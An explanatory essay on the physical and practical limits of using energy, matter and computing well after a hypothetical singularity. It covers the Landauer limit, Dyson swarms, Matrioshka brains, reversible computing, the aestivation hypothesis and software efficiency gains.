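# Can humanity's use of computing and matter be fully optimised, and what would that mean for resource use after a singularity?

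## What does it mean to use computing and matter well?

Many writers on the long-run future expect technology to give humanity, or whatever succeeds it, far more energy, matter and computing power than it has now. This raises the questions of whether anyone could ever use these resources as well as possible and, if not, whether it would still be worth having more of them. The answers depend mostly on physics, computer science and ethics.

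These resources are supposed to come from a capability jump, more often called the singularity. This is a rapid rise in technological ability, usually expected from AI that improves AI and automates industry. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity" in a 1993 essay. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If the century after 1925 had gone at that pace, people would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929.

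Such a jump would raise capacity, meaning the amount of computing, energy and matter available, regardless of how it is used. Suppose a civilisation has a million times as many computers as exist today, all running at full load, but uses them only to generate and delete random numbers that nobody wants or looks at. However good the hardware is, the civilisation gets nothing from it. A village that uses its only laptop for something sensible, such as keeping the clinic's appointments, does better.

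### Three efficiencies and a product

The example is artificial, but it separates three kinds of efficiency that people tend to lump together. Physical efficiency is the number of operations (elementary steps such as adding two numbers) that a machine performs per joule of energy or per kilogram of matter. Algorithmic efficiency is the number of finished results per operation. A good route planner, for example, finds the same route in fewer steps than a bad one. Efficiency in value is how much each finished result is worth. Engineers can measure joules and count operations, but they have no instrument for measuring worth, and people disagree about it.

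Multiplied together with the resources, these give the total:

value = resources × operations per unit of resource × results per operation × worth per result

The units cancel, so that joules go in at one end and worth comes out at the other. With small invented numbers:

| Case | Energy (joules) | Operations per joule | Results per operation | Worth per result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
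| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 5 | 50 |
| Ten times the energy | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 5 | 500 |
| Ten times the energy, results worth a tenth | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Chips ten times better, software ten times worse | 100 | 100 | 0.001 | 5 | 50 |
| Every factor doubled | 200 | 20 | 0.02 | 10 | 800 |
| A million times the energy, worthless results | 100,000,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

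The four factors multiply, so a tenfold loss in one cancels a tenfold gain in another. Doubling all four gives a sixteenfold increase. Only worth per result can be negative, and when it is, extra capacity does harm.

The three efficiencies multiplied together give value-efficiency, the value achieved per unit of resources used. For the whole world economy, a crude version of this is economic output per unit of energy. According to the foreword to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), global energy demand grew six-fold over 75 years while the world economy grew 14-fold. Output per unit of energy therefore rose by a factor of about 2.3, and the rest of the growth came from using more energy. Economic output is a poor measure of value, however, since it includes cigarettes as well as cancer treatment.

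MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply growth rates in the same way. On their 2025 figures, the raw computation used in leading AI training runs had been growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms were also reducing the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year, so "effective" training compute was rising more than tenfold. For running trained models, they multiply a 2.5-fold yearly rise in hardware by a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, which would let the population of AI workers grow 25-fold a year. They estimate growth only in research effort, and put no growth rate on the value of the research, which would be a further factor.

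They also expect the acceleration to be uneven. Fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, would speed up more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, and human judgement and institutions would speed up least. If so, algorithms might improve fastest, and decisions about what is worth computing might lag behind everything else.

In today's data centres, growing use is already offsetting gains in efficiency. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, energy use per AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year. Yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and those that focus on AI used 50% more. More people use AI, and they have taken up video generation, long chains of reasoning and agents that work through many steps on their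 own, all of which can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text query. Two years of tenfold gains would cut the energy needed for a given task by a factor of 100, but a user who switched to tasks 100 times heavier would use as much energy per task as before. Whether that is a loss depends on how much each result is worth. A video that takes a thousand times the energy of a text answer might be worth a thousand times as much, or less than the text, and electricity figures don't measure that.

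The formula is a simplification, and some of what it leaves out is important.

Results are rarely all worth the same. The first accurate forecast of tomorrow's storm may save lives, but a thousandth copy of it won't save anyone else. Similarly, another million adds little to a billionaire's life. People disagree about whether the value of a whole civilisation also levels off as it grows.

The factors also depend on each other. Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli built computers at MIT for simulating cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same simple rule. They report in *Cellular Automata Machines* that a design specialised for this work has such large advantages that for big experiments "it becomes absurd to use any other kind of computer". The number of operations a designer can get from a joule therefore depends on which results somebody wants, so it makes little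 sense to perfect the hardware before choosing its purpose.

"Unit of resource" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a joule, a kilogram or a second. A machine that does the most per joule may be very slow, and one that does the most per second may waste energy.

The most awkward omission is that much of what people value is not computing. For timber or steel, one can replace "operations" with whatever the material does, such as holding up a roof. But people can value a forest as it stands, with no processing, and the product for that forest would be zero.

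### Three meanings of "fully optimised"

Someone who asks whether humanity could fully optimise its resources may be asking about a physical limit, a proof, or a high score, and the answer can differ for each.

Physical limits are the easiest to state. For example, the Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. It equals k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3×10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A computer that used exactly this much energy for each erased bit would erase bits as efficiently as physics allows, even if it only erased random numbers and did nothing useful.

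"Fully optimised" can also mean that someone has an arrangement and has proved that no other is better. For example, a van that must visit ten addresses in a loop has 181,440 possible routes. A computer can check them all in a moment, and the driver then knows which is shortest. A driver who chose that route by luck would also have the best one, but wouldn't know it. The difference between having the best arrangement and knowing that it is the best is minor for ten addresses, but very important for the matter of a solar system, where nobody could list the options.

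The last meaning of using computing and matter well is coming close to the best achievable value. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. This standard is laxer than proof, because it leaves room for error and nobody has to know that they have met it. It is also broader, because it includes how much each result is worth, which can't be inferred from a physical limit.

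How much a civilisation could physically waste and still be near-best depends on how value grows. If value stops rising once everyone has a good life, a civilisation that passed that point long ago may be near-best even if its computers use a thousand times the least possible energy. But if all value comes from computing and rises in proportion to the amount done, the same civilisation, if short of energy, would get a thousandth of the value it could. It may therefore be impossible to prove that computing and matter are fully optimised, but that would not settle whether people could reach 90% of the best possible value.

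### Computronium, Dyson swarms and the Kardashev scale

Discussions of very large capacity rely on a few terms from physics and astronomy, with some help from science fiction.

Computronium is a hypothetical arrangement of matter that computes as efficiently as physics allows. *Computronium*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it more loosely as physical resources arranged in the best way for computing. Popular accounts credit the word to Margolus and Toffoli, but there is clearer evidence that they coined a related term, "programmable matter". Sophia Chen, writing for the American Physical Society, reports that they coined it in 1991 to describe their CAM-8 machine. When a correspondent asked where "computronium" came from, Leitl (1998) answered with a passage from Margolus, who expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be "macroscopic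 crystalline arrays of identical invertible computing elements". The steps of an invertible element can run backwards. Given what Margolus and Toffoli found about specialised machines, there may be no single computronium that is best for every task.

A Dyson swarm, a large set of orbiting collectors that captures much or all of a star's light, would increase the resources available. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960 and credited it to Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*. Wright (2020), a review of the subject, recounts that readers took Dyson to mean a solid shell. Dyson replied that a shell was mechanically impossible and that he had proposed a "swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star". Wright's analysis supports the correction. A star exerts no net gravitational pull on a uniform shell around it, so nothing would hold the shell in place,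 and without constant steering it could drift into the star. Wright also finds that the best size for a swarm depends on whether its builders want it for computing, for other work or for sending out energy, so a swarm can be optimal only for a particular purpose.

The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the power they use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev introduced it in 1964, with Type II for a civilisation that commands the whole output of its star and Type III for one that does so across its galaxy. Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous. On Sagan's version Type 1 uses 10¹⁶ watts and each further step is a factor of 10¹⁰, which gives

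K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

with P in watts. The Sun gives off about 4×10²⁶ watts, so a complete swarm around it would score just under 2.1. The scale tracks only the first factor in the product. The civilisation with the random numbers would rank high on it.

The "cosmic endowment" extends beyond a single star. The EA Forum's *Universe's resources* defines it as the physical resources in the universe that humanity can currently reach.

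### How much humanity uses now

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2×10¹³ watts. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) gives the IEA's figure for 2025 as 655 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), an average of 2.1×10¹³ watts. The Energy Institute's total of more than 600 exajoules averages 1.9×10¹³ watts or a little above.

That gives a score of about 0.73 on Sagan's formula. The scale is logarithmic, so humanity would still need some 500 times its present power to reach Type 1. Energy demand grew by 1.3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, and at that rate reaching Type 1 would take nearly five centuries. People who expect a capability jump don't expect growth to continue at that rate.

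Computing uses a small share of humanity's energy. The IEA puts data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours, or about 55 gigawatts on average. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts the world's electricity consumption at 28,600 terawatt-hours. Data centres used 1.7% of that electricity, and roughly 0.3% of all the energy humans used. Simple uses of AI take very little electricity. If a short AI text query replaced every conventional web search, those queries would use under 4 terawatt-hours a year.

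The share is rising. Earlier in 2026 the IEA projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, close to the path in its 2025 report. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports a newer figure of about 1,000 terawatt-hours from the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) specifies that this figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which assumes that governments keep roughly to the course they have announced. Using 1,000 terawatt-hours in a year would mean an average of about 114 gigawatts.

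A million times today's data-centre computing would draw 5.5×10¹⁶ watts at today's efficiency. That is around 2,700 times humanity's total power use, about a third of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and slightly above Type 1 on Sagan's scale. With hardware a thousand times more efficient, the same amount of computing would need 5.5×10¹³ watts, less than three times what humanity uses today.

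## How much computing could the solar system support?

The Sun gives off 3.8×10²⁶ watts, about 7×10¹⁵ times what today's data centres draw. How much computing this could power depends on the minimum energy needed for each step of computing. Erasing a bit is the only kind of step with a firm physical minimum, called the Landauer limit.

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains where the limit comes from. The laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one. When a computer resets a bit to 0, whatever the bit held before, the record of the old value therefore has to go somewhere. If it went into another bit, the computer would only have moved it. If it goes into the jostling of nearby molecules, it adds at least k_B ln 2 to their entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements they could be in. At temperature T, that much entropy comes with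 at least k_B T ln 2 of heat. At 300 K, a warm room, this gives

energy per erased bit = 1.38×10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules

erasures per second = 3.8×10²⁶ / 2.9×10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3×10⁴⁷

Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, reach about the same figure for a structure at 290 K. They assume that each floating-point operation (such as multiplying two decimal numbers) takes roughly a thousand bit operations, which gives about 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations a second. They also estimate that an average modern computer uses millions of times as much energy as the Landauer limit requires. A Sun-powered machine at the limit would therefore have roughly 10²² times the capacity of today's data centres, partly from the extra power and partly from more efficient hardware.

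The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, so a colder machine could do more computing with the same energy. Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps deep space at about 2.7 K. At that temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.6×10⁻²³ joules, so the Sun's output could power about 1.5×10⁴⁹ erasures a second, over a hundred times as many as at room temperature.

### Why a cold computer has to be enormous

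A machine that runs on sunlight must eventually release the energy it absorbs, nearly always as heat. It can't store the energy for long, because in less than a thousand years the Sun emits enough to take Jupiter apart atom by atom and throw the pieces out of the solar system, as Wright notes in the 2020 review.

In space the only practical way to lose heat is to radiate it, and the power a square metre can radiate rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Cooling a machine from 300 K to 3 K cuts the energy needed for each erasure by a factor of a hundred, but it also cuts the heat each square metre of radiator sheds by a factor of a hundred million. The table shows how large a shell around the Sun would have to be to radiate all the Sun's power from its outer face. (An astronomical unit, or au, is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.) The last column shows the result of spreading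 Jupiter's mass, which is most of the mass of the planets, evenly over the shell.

| Temperature | Energy per erased bit (joules) | Erasures per second | Radius of shell (au) | Jupiter's mass per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.9×10⁻²¹ | 1.3×10⁴⁷ | 1.7 | 2,300 kg |
| 100 K | 9.6×10⁻²² | 4.0×10⁴⁷ | 16 | 28 kg |
| 30 K | 2.9×10⁻²² | 1.3×10⁴⁸ | 170 | 230 g |
| 10 K | 9.6×10⁻²³ | 4.0×10⁴⁸ | 1,600 | 2.8 g |
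| 2.7 K | 2.6×10⁻²³ | 1.5×10⁴⁹ | 21,000 | 0.015 g |

The last row overstates the cold machine's performance, because the calculation leaves out the radiation that falls on the shell from outside. A shell at the same temperature as its surroundings absorbs as much radiation as it emits, so no radiator of finite size could remove the machine's waste heat. Starlight also warms the Sun's neighbourhood a little, and Wright takes about 4 K as the lowest practical temperature, which still allows about 10⁴⁹ erasures a second.

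Material is another obstacle. Below about 0.8 grams per square metre, sunlight pushes a sheet outwards harder than the Sun's gravity pulls it in, so a thinner shell needs some way to avoid being blown away. Jupiter's mass at that density would cover a sphere about 2,900 au in radius, with a temperature of about 7 K. (Wright gives 30 au, which looks like a mistake, since a sphere of that size would have several kilograms on each square metre.) A sheet this thin might radiate heat, but it would leave very little material for computers or for carrying heat to the surface. Much of the mass may also be unsuitable. Lacki (2016) points out in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* that gas giants are mostly hydrogen and helium, and builders of space habitats would probably want heavier elements.

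Distance also slows communication. Light takes about half an hour to cross the 300 K shell and eight months to cross the one at 2.7 K. This delay matters less for tasks that can be split into parts that rarely need to communicate.

### What a Dyson swarm could achieve

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, works out the ceiling more carefully. Sunlight already carries some entropy when it arrives, and the machine has to pass this on as well as the entropy it makes by erasing bits. For a complete shell, Wright's formula is

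erasures per second = (4/3) × L / (k_B T ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

where L is the star's power, T the temperature of the shell and T* that of the star's surface. The last bracket is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work. The 4/3 looks as though it breaks the Landauer limit, but it comes from the way warm surfaces radiate: some of the heat leaves in colder parts of the radiation than the surface temperature suggests, so some erasures cost less than k_B T ln 2. At 300 K the two corrections together raise the simple estimate from 1.3×10⁴⁷ to 1.7×10⁴⁷.

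To reach this limit, a machine would have to take in light without leaking any back towards the star. Wright's evidence that physics allows this is the optical circulator, a device that sends light arriving from one direction out through a different port. Wright deliberately considers what is possible in principle, and a real swarm would do worse.

A shell at 1 au already turns roughly 95% of sunlight into usable work, so efficiency has little room to improve. A larger shell would support more computing mainly because it would be cooler, which reduces the energy needed for each erasure. But computing rises only with the fourth root of the shell's mass, so doubling the mass adds about 20%, and doubling the computing takes 16 times the mass. Wright concludes that most swarms would be fairly warm, because their builders would have better uses for the material than cooling the swarm a little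 further.

Builders with very little material would do best to put it close to the star, at around 1.6 times the star's radius if the material could survive the heat. A panel there runs hot and wastes energy, but it intercepts so much more light that it still does more work than one farther out. As the swarm grows, the panels start to shade each other and the best distance from the star increases. On random orbits, panels with the same total area as a full shell catch only 63% of the light, and twice that area catches 86%.

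#### Matrioshka brains

Robert Bradbury proposed a "Matrioshka brain", a set of shells nested like Russian dolls around a star. The innermost shell runs on sunlight, the next on the inner shell's waste heat, and so on outwards until the heat is too cool to use. This seems an obvious way to get more computing from the same star.

At the Landauer limit, Wright finds, it gains nothing. Take a star at 5,800 K with an inner shell at 400 K and an outer one at 100 K. Apart from a constant that is the same for both shells, the formula gives

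inner shell: 1/400 − 1/5,800

outer shell: 1/100 − 1/400

total: 1/100 − 1/5,800

The 1/400 cancels, and the total is the same as the outer shell would have achieved alone. The entropy the machine can produce depends only on the temperatures at which light enters and leaves it. An inner shell takes over some of the outer shell's erasures and uses more energy for each one. If the engines fall short of the Carnot limit, adding inner shells reduces the total.

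Computers that work far above the Landauer limit are an exception. They waste nearly all their energy, so they would use roughly the same energy per operation whether warm or cold. The amount of computing then depends on how much work the shells can extract, and the same energy can do work more than once on its way out. Wright calculates that five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K, could do work at 3.56 times the rate at which the star supplies energy. An infinite number of shells over the same range would reach only about 5.4 times that rate. A Matrioshka brain therefore makes some sense for a civilisation with inefficient chips, but better chips would make the inner shells pointless.

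### One kilogram against the whole Sun

Lloyd calculates that one kilogram of matter could perform up to 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations a second, over 30 times the figure for computing at 2.7 K with the Sun's entire power output. This bound seems to make computing on the scale of the solar system unnecessary.

The calculation starts from how fast a quantum system can change. By a theorem of Margolus and Lev Levitin, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to move from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it. (ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.) Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so

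maximum operations per second = 2E / πħ

A kilogram contains 9×10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², and putting this into the formula gives Lloyd's number. The total speed doesn't depend on how the energy is divided among logic gates, because with twice as many gates, each gets half the energy and runs at half the speed.

The Landauer limit restricts how many bits a computer can erase with the energy it uses up, while Lloyd's bound restricts how fast it can compute with the energy it contains, so neither can replace the other. At 300 K, a computer can erase about 3.5×10²⁰ bits with one joule, which turns the joule into waste heat. The same joule inside an ideal machine allows up to 6×10³³ changes of state every second for as long as it stays there, because a change of state doesn't have to use energy up.

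Lloyd acknowledges that the "ultimate laptop" would be highly impractical. All its matter would have to be converted to energy, at a temperature of about 600 million degrees, and controlled precisely. It would also make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which produces heat. Lloyd finds that a one-litre machine could shed this heat only if it made fewer than one error in every 10¹⁰ operations. Even then, it would need a power throughput of 4×10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output.

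Matter that stays in the form of ordinary atoms is a more sensible case. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored a bit and changed state 10¹⁵ times a second, which is about what the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons would allow, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. An Earth's mass of this matter could perform 6×10⁶⁴. The Sun's output can power only 1.3×10⁴⁷ erasures a second at 300 K, so this machine could erase only about one bit for every 5×10¹⁷ operations. Energy is by far the tighter limit if computers have to erase a bit at nearly every step, as they do today, but matter and speed become important too if computers can nearly always avoid erasing.

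### Computing without erasing

Ordinary logic throws information away. An AND gate takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. When it returns 0, any of three input pairs could have produced the result, and the gate keeps no record of which one did. Reversible computing replaces such gates with ones that can run backwards. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, leaves the first two alone and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, so it loses no information. When the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two.

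In the early 1970s Charles Bennett of IBM showed that any computation can be done using only reversible steps. The simplest method is to run the program while saving every intermediate result, copy out the answer, and then run the whole program in reverse. This returns the working memory to its starting state without erasing anything. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, note that energy is then needed only to set up the input and write the output. In principle a machine could therefore perform any number of steps using almost no energy.

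Fredkin and Toffoli imagined a computer made of perfectly elastic billiard balls, which would compute by colliding and lose no energy, but noise would disrupt it. According to *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (Earley, 2022), Bennett showed that even the gravity of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would scramble the balls' motion within a hundred or so collisions. More solid designs last longer, but according to *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021), any long computation is bound to meet occasional errors, which can spread until they ruin it. A machine that performed 10⁴⁷ steps a second and made one error per trillion steps would make 10³⁵ errors a second.

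Correcting an error takes energy even in a reversible computer. The computer can swap the faulty bit for a clean one, but it then has a record of the error, which it must eventually use energy to erase to make room for others. According to *Thermodynamic cost of reversible computing*, a reversible computer must also correct every error caused by noise because it has to preserve all its information, and this inevitably releases heat.

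The amount of heat depends on the error rate. *Reversible Fault-Tolerant Logic* describes error correction as requiring a supply of fresh zeros. If each of 1,000 bits has picked up a hundredth of a bit of entropy, a suitable scheme can concentrate the disorder into 10 bits and replace just those. When errors are rare, this produces much less heat than ordinary computing, but the advantage shrinks quickly as the error rate rises.

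Speed has a cost as well. Earley proves that any reversible computer that exchanges heat with its surroundings must produce entropy, and that the least amount per operation is proportional to how fast the computer runs. At half speed, each operation costs half as much. That suggests running as slowly as possible, but Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that if errors happen at a constant rate over time, a slower operation gives them longer to happen. With invented units, the trade-off looks like this:

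| Time per operation | Cost of speed | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The best speed is where the two energy losses are equal, and their total there is still above zero. A designer who is short of computers rather than energy would run them faster.

Reversible computers make better use of extra material than ordinary ones. On Earley's formula, a civilisation that can shed a fixed amount of heat can double its computing by building four times as many processors and running each at half speed. Wright's ordinary computers need 16 times the material for the same gain. Reversible computers also gain more from size. An ordinary computer can work only as fast as its surface can shed heat, so its total speed grows with the square of its radius. Earley finds that a reversible computer's total speed grows with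 the radius to the power 2.5. A 100-fold increase in radius would therefore multiply an ordinary computer's total speed by 10,000 and a reversible one's by 100,000, though each part of the reversible computer would run at a tenth of its former speed.

According to Wright's 2020 review, a Sun-powered machine can clear about 10⁴⁷ bits of memory a second whether or not its logic is reversible. For an ordinary computer, that is roughly how much computing it can do. For a reversible one, it limits how fast the machine can get rid of errors and other waste, and the amount of computing could be far greater. Nobody can say how much greater without knowing how reliable the hardware would be, so there is no single number for the most computing the solar system could support.

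### Waiting for a colder universe

If erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is getting colder, a civilisation might get more computing from the same energy by waiting. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. They proposed it to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Advanced civilisations may have secured their resources early and gone dormant until computing takes less energy.

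Waiting for the universe to cool could greatly increase the amount of computing that a given amount of energy supports. The background radiation cools exponentially as space expands, but only to a limit. An accelerating universe has a horizon beyond which nothing can ever reach an observer, and this horizon gives off faint radiation at about 2.7×10⁻³⁰ K. The background will drop below that temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. Erasing a bit would then take about 10³⁰ times less energy than it does at today's background temperature. By this estimate, the Earth's mass, converted to energy and used then, would power more computing than converting the whole observable universe to energy now.

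Sandberg and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve the full gain. Near 10⁻³⁰ K, a machine the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need about 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. They consider 10⁻⁸ K more realistic. The universe will cool to that temperature in around 270 billion years, and below it quantum effects replace heat as the main cause of errors. Erasing a bit at 10⁻⁸ K would still take some 300 million times less energy than it does at today's background temperature.

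Bennett and colleagues reply that the argument should be based on negentropy, which is what a computer needs to erase bits. Negentropy is the gap between a system's entropy and the most it could have. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error, at any temperature and at any time. For example, a civilisation with a hot rock and a cold rock can run an engine between them, use the work to erase bits and put the unwanted entropy into the cold rock, until the rocks are equally warm. The temperature of deep space doesn't affect this process, so waiting wouldn't allow any more erasures from the two rocks.

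The universe today is full of such differences. In Sandberg and colleagues' argument, energy is stored in something that can do work but can't absorb entropy. All the entropy then has to go into the background radiation, so the radiation's temperature matters. Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting would help in that situation, but say no one is in it. Waiting would help only once a civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had evened out every difference within it.

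At that point patience pays, and their model shows by how much. Suppose the remaining matter is at 300 K and the background falls from 3 K to 0.3 K. The number of bits that the civilisation can erase is proportional to

x − 1 − ln x

where x is the temperature of the matter divided by that of the background. A civilisation that acts at once has x = 100 and gets about 94 units. Its matter is then as cold as the background, and if it goes on using each tiny difference as the background cools, it gains almost nothing more. One that waits has x = 1,000 and gets about 992, over ten times as much. Bennett and colleagues warn that the model is crude, and that the incentive might not survive a more realistic treatment of the expanding universe.

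The reply seems right about the thermodynamics. It also removes a reason for leaving resources idle, because a civilisation that manages its entropy carefully can compute now and still benefit later from whatever advantage the cold brings. A Dyson swarm doesn't manage its entropy this way, since it radiates its waste heat irretrievably into space. But unused sunlight escapes into space anyway, and a swarm can't store much of it. Sandberg and colleagues also calculate that a typical star radiates away less than 0.1% of its mass over its lifetime, so even a civilisation that planned to wait would lose little by letting its star shine and might as well use the light.

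### A limit for the whole reachable universe

The horizon that stops the cooling also limits how much energy anyone can collect. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculate the most information a civilisation could ever process in one place. They imagine self-copying machines spreading out at nearly the speed of light, turning the matter they find into radiation and beaming it home. Because space keeps expanding, only machines that stop within half the distance to the horizon can get their energy back, which rules out seven eighths of the volume. The expansion also stretches the radiation on its way, so on average only an eighth of its energy arrives. In the simplest version of the calculation, the civilisation receives one sixty-fourth of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5×10⁶⁷ joules.

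Dividing this energy by the amount needed to process a bit at the temperature of the horizon gives 1.35×10¹²⁰ bits. If the machines stayed where they are and sent back answers instead of energy, they would lose contact with home before finishing, and the total would be about a sixth as large. Dark energy that grows stronger over time would make the limit much lower. The horizon would then get warmer, so computing early would be better.

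Krauss and Starkman use their result to calculate an end date for Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 months to two years. Going from 1 to 10¹²⁰ takes about 400 doublings, or 600 years at 18 months each. The time would be shorter starting from today's computers rather than from a single bit.

The limit for the reachable universe, like the figures for the Sun, counts bit erasures, each of which uses some energy. Reversible steps could again add to it, though errors would eventually use up the energy. The Sun's light over its remaining five billion years or so could erase about 2×10⁶⁴ bits at 300 K. The limit for the reachable universe is about 6×10⁵⁵ times higher. A factor of about 6×10²³ comes from having more energy, and a factor of 10³² comes from using it at a much lower temperature, where erasing a bit takes less energy.

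## Could anyone find the best use of that capacity?

A machine that ran on all the Sun's power would still need a design, programs and something worth computing. Engineers and planners already make such choices with today's resources, and their experience gives some idea of how close anyone could come to the best use of that power.

### The best hardware depends on the task

The physicist Suzanne Gildert, in *Why “Computronium” is really “Unobtanium”*, argues that no arrangement of matter is best for every computation. In a simple video game, where each pixel depends only on its own previous state, a processor with a thousand small cores can update a thousand pixels at once. The same processor is poor at finding the hundredth value of the sequence zₙ₊₁ = zₙ² + 3zₙ + 1, because each value depends on the one before. One core works while the other 999 sit idle, so a single fast core would do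 better.

Any general-purpose computer can run both programs, but not necessarily quickly. As Gildert remarks, you could do your accounts on an abacus. At the other extreme, a helium atom is no use for anything except "computing" its own energy levels, but it does so with far fewer resources than a desktop computer needs to simulate them. A physicist can read off the answer from the light of a glowing tube of helium.

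One possible solution is matter that rearranges itself for each job. Gildert objects that rearranging takes time and needs its own program, whose author would have to know which jobs were coming. The objection is strong for a machine that changes jobs every second but weak for one that runs the same job for a century. If rearranging took a day, the century-long job would lose less than 0.003% of its time.

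A better reply is that a few designs might cover nearly everything worth computing. *Thoughts On Computronium* reports that Fugaku, then the world's fastest supercomputer, performed about 15 billion floating-point operations per second for each watt, compared with 90 to 100 billion for two Nvidia graphics cards and about 67 billion for a small Apple desktop. The figures are rough because they mix different precisions of arithmetic, but the efficiencies of these machines, built for very different buyers, were within a factor of seven of each other.

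However, all these figures are for the same kind of arithmetic, so they show only that designs for similar work end up with similar efficiency. The post also estimates that the human brain is 10,000 times as efficient as the graphics cards, on the generous assumption that every neuron fires at its maximum rate. But that efficiency doesn't carry over to every task, since few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads.

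No short list of designs could be best for every conceivable task. A circuit that takes eight bits and answers yes or no has 256 possible inputs, so there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, functions it might have to compute. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that, as the number of inputs grows, almost all such functions need circuits nearly as big as a full table of answers. But people want to compute very few of them. Much of the computing in science, graphics and AI consists of multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), so a chip that does this well serves all three. A few types of chip may therefore be enough for the jobs people run today. Nobody knows whether they would be enough for a far more advanced civilisation.

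### Better programs for old problems

Matrix multiplication also shows how much performance ordinary software can waste. Charles Leiserson and colleagues, in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), multiplied two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns on a computer with 18 cores. They started with a few lines of Python, a popular but slow language, and improved the program step by step:

| Version | Time (seconds) | Speed-up over Python |
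|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,553 | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 | 11 |
| C | 543 | 47 |
| C, with the work spread over all cores | 70 | 366 |
| Matrices split into blocks that fit in fast memory | 3.8 | 6,727 |
| Several numbers handled per instruction | 1.1 | 23,224 |
| Instructions chosen by hand for this chip | 0.41 | 62,806 |

Rewriting the program cut its running time from seven hours to less than half a second on the same hardware. Every version did the same 137 billion multiplications and additions, so all of the gain came from reducing overheads and fitting the program to the chip. Even the last version reached only about 40% of the chip's theoretical peak performance.

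The experiment exaggerates how much waste is left, because few people who need large matrices write the loops themselves. In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer's own Python loops took over two minutes to multiply two smaller matrices, while a standard library took 40 milliseconds. Slow code can also be a sensible choice. In the MIT lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) lists correctness, clarity and maintainability among the things that may matter more than speed. Fast hardware lets programmers give up some speed for these qualities.

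Some waste remains even where experts have tried to remove it. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes programs, scores them automatically and uses the best as starting points for new ones. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, and the new rule makes this less common. Google reported that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. If every data centre could save as much, about 0.4 of the 55 gigawatts they draw would be freed. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

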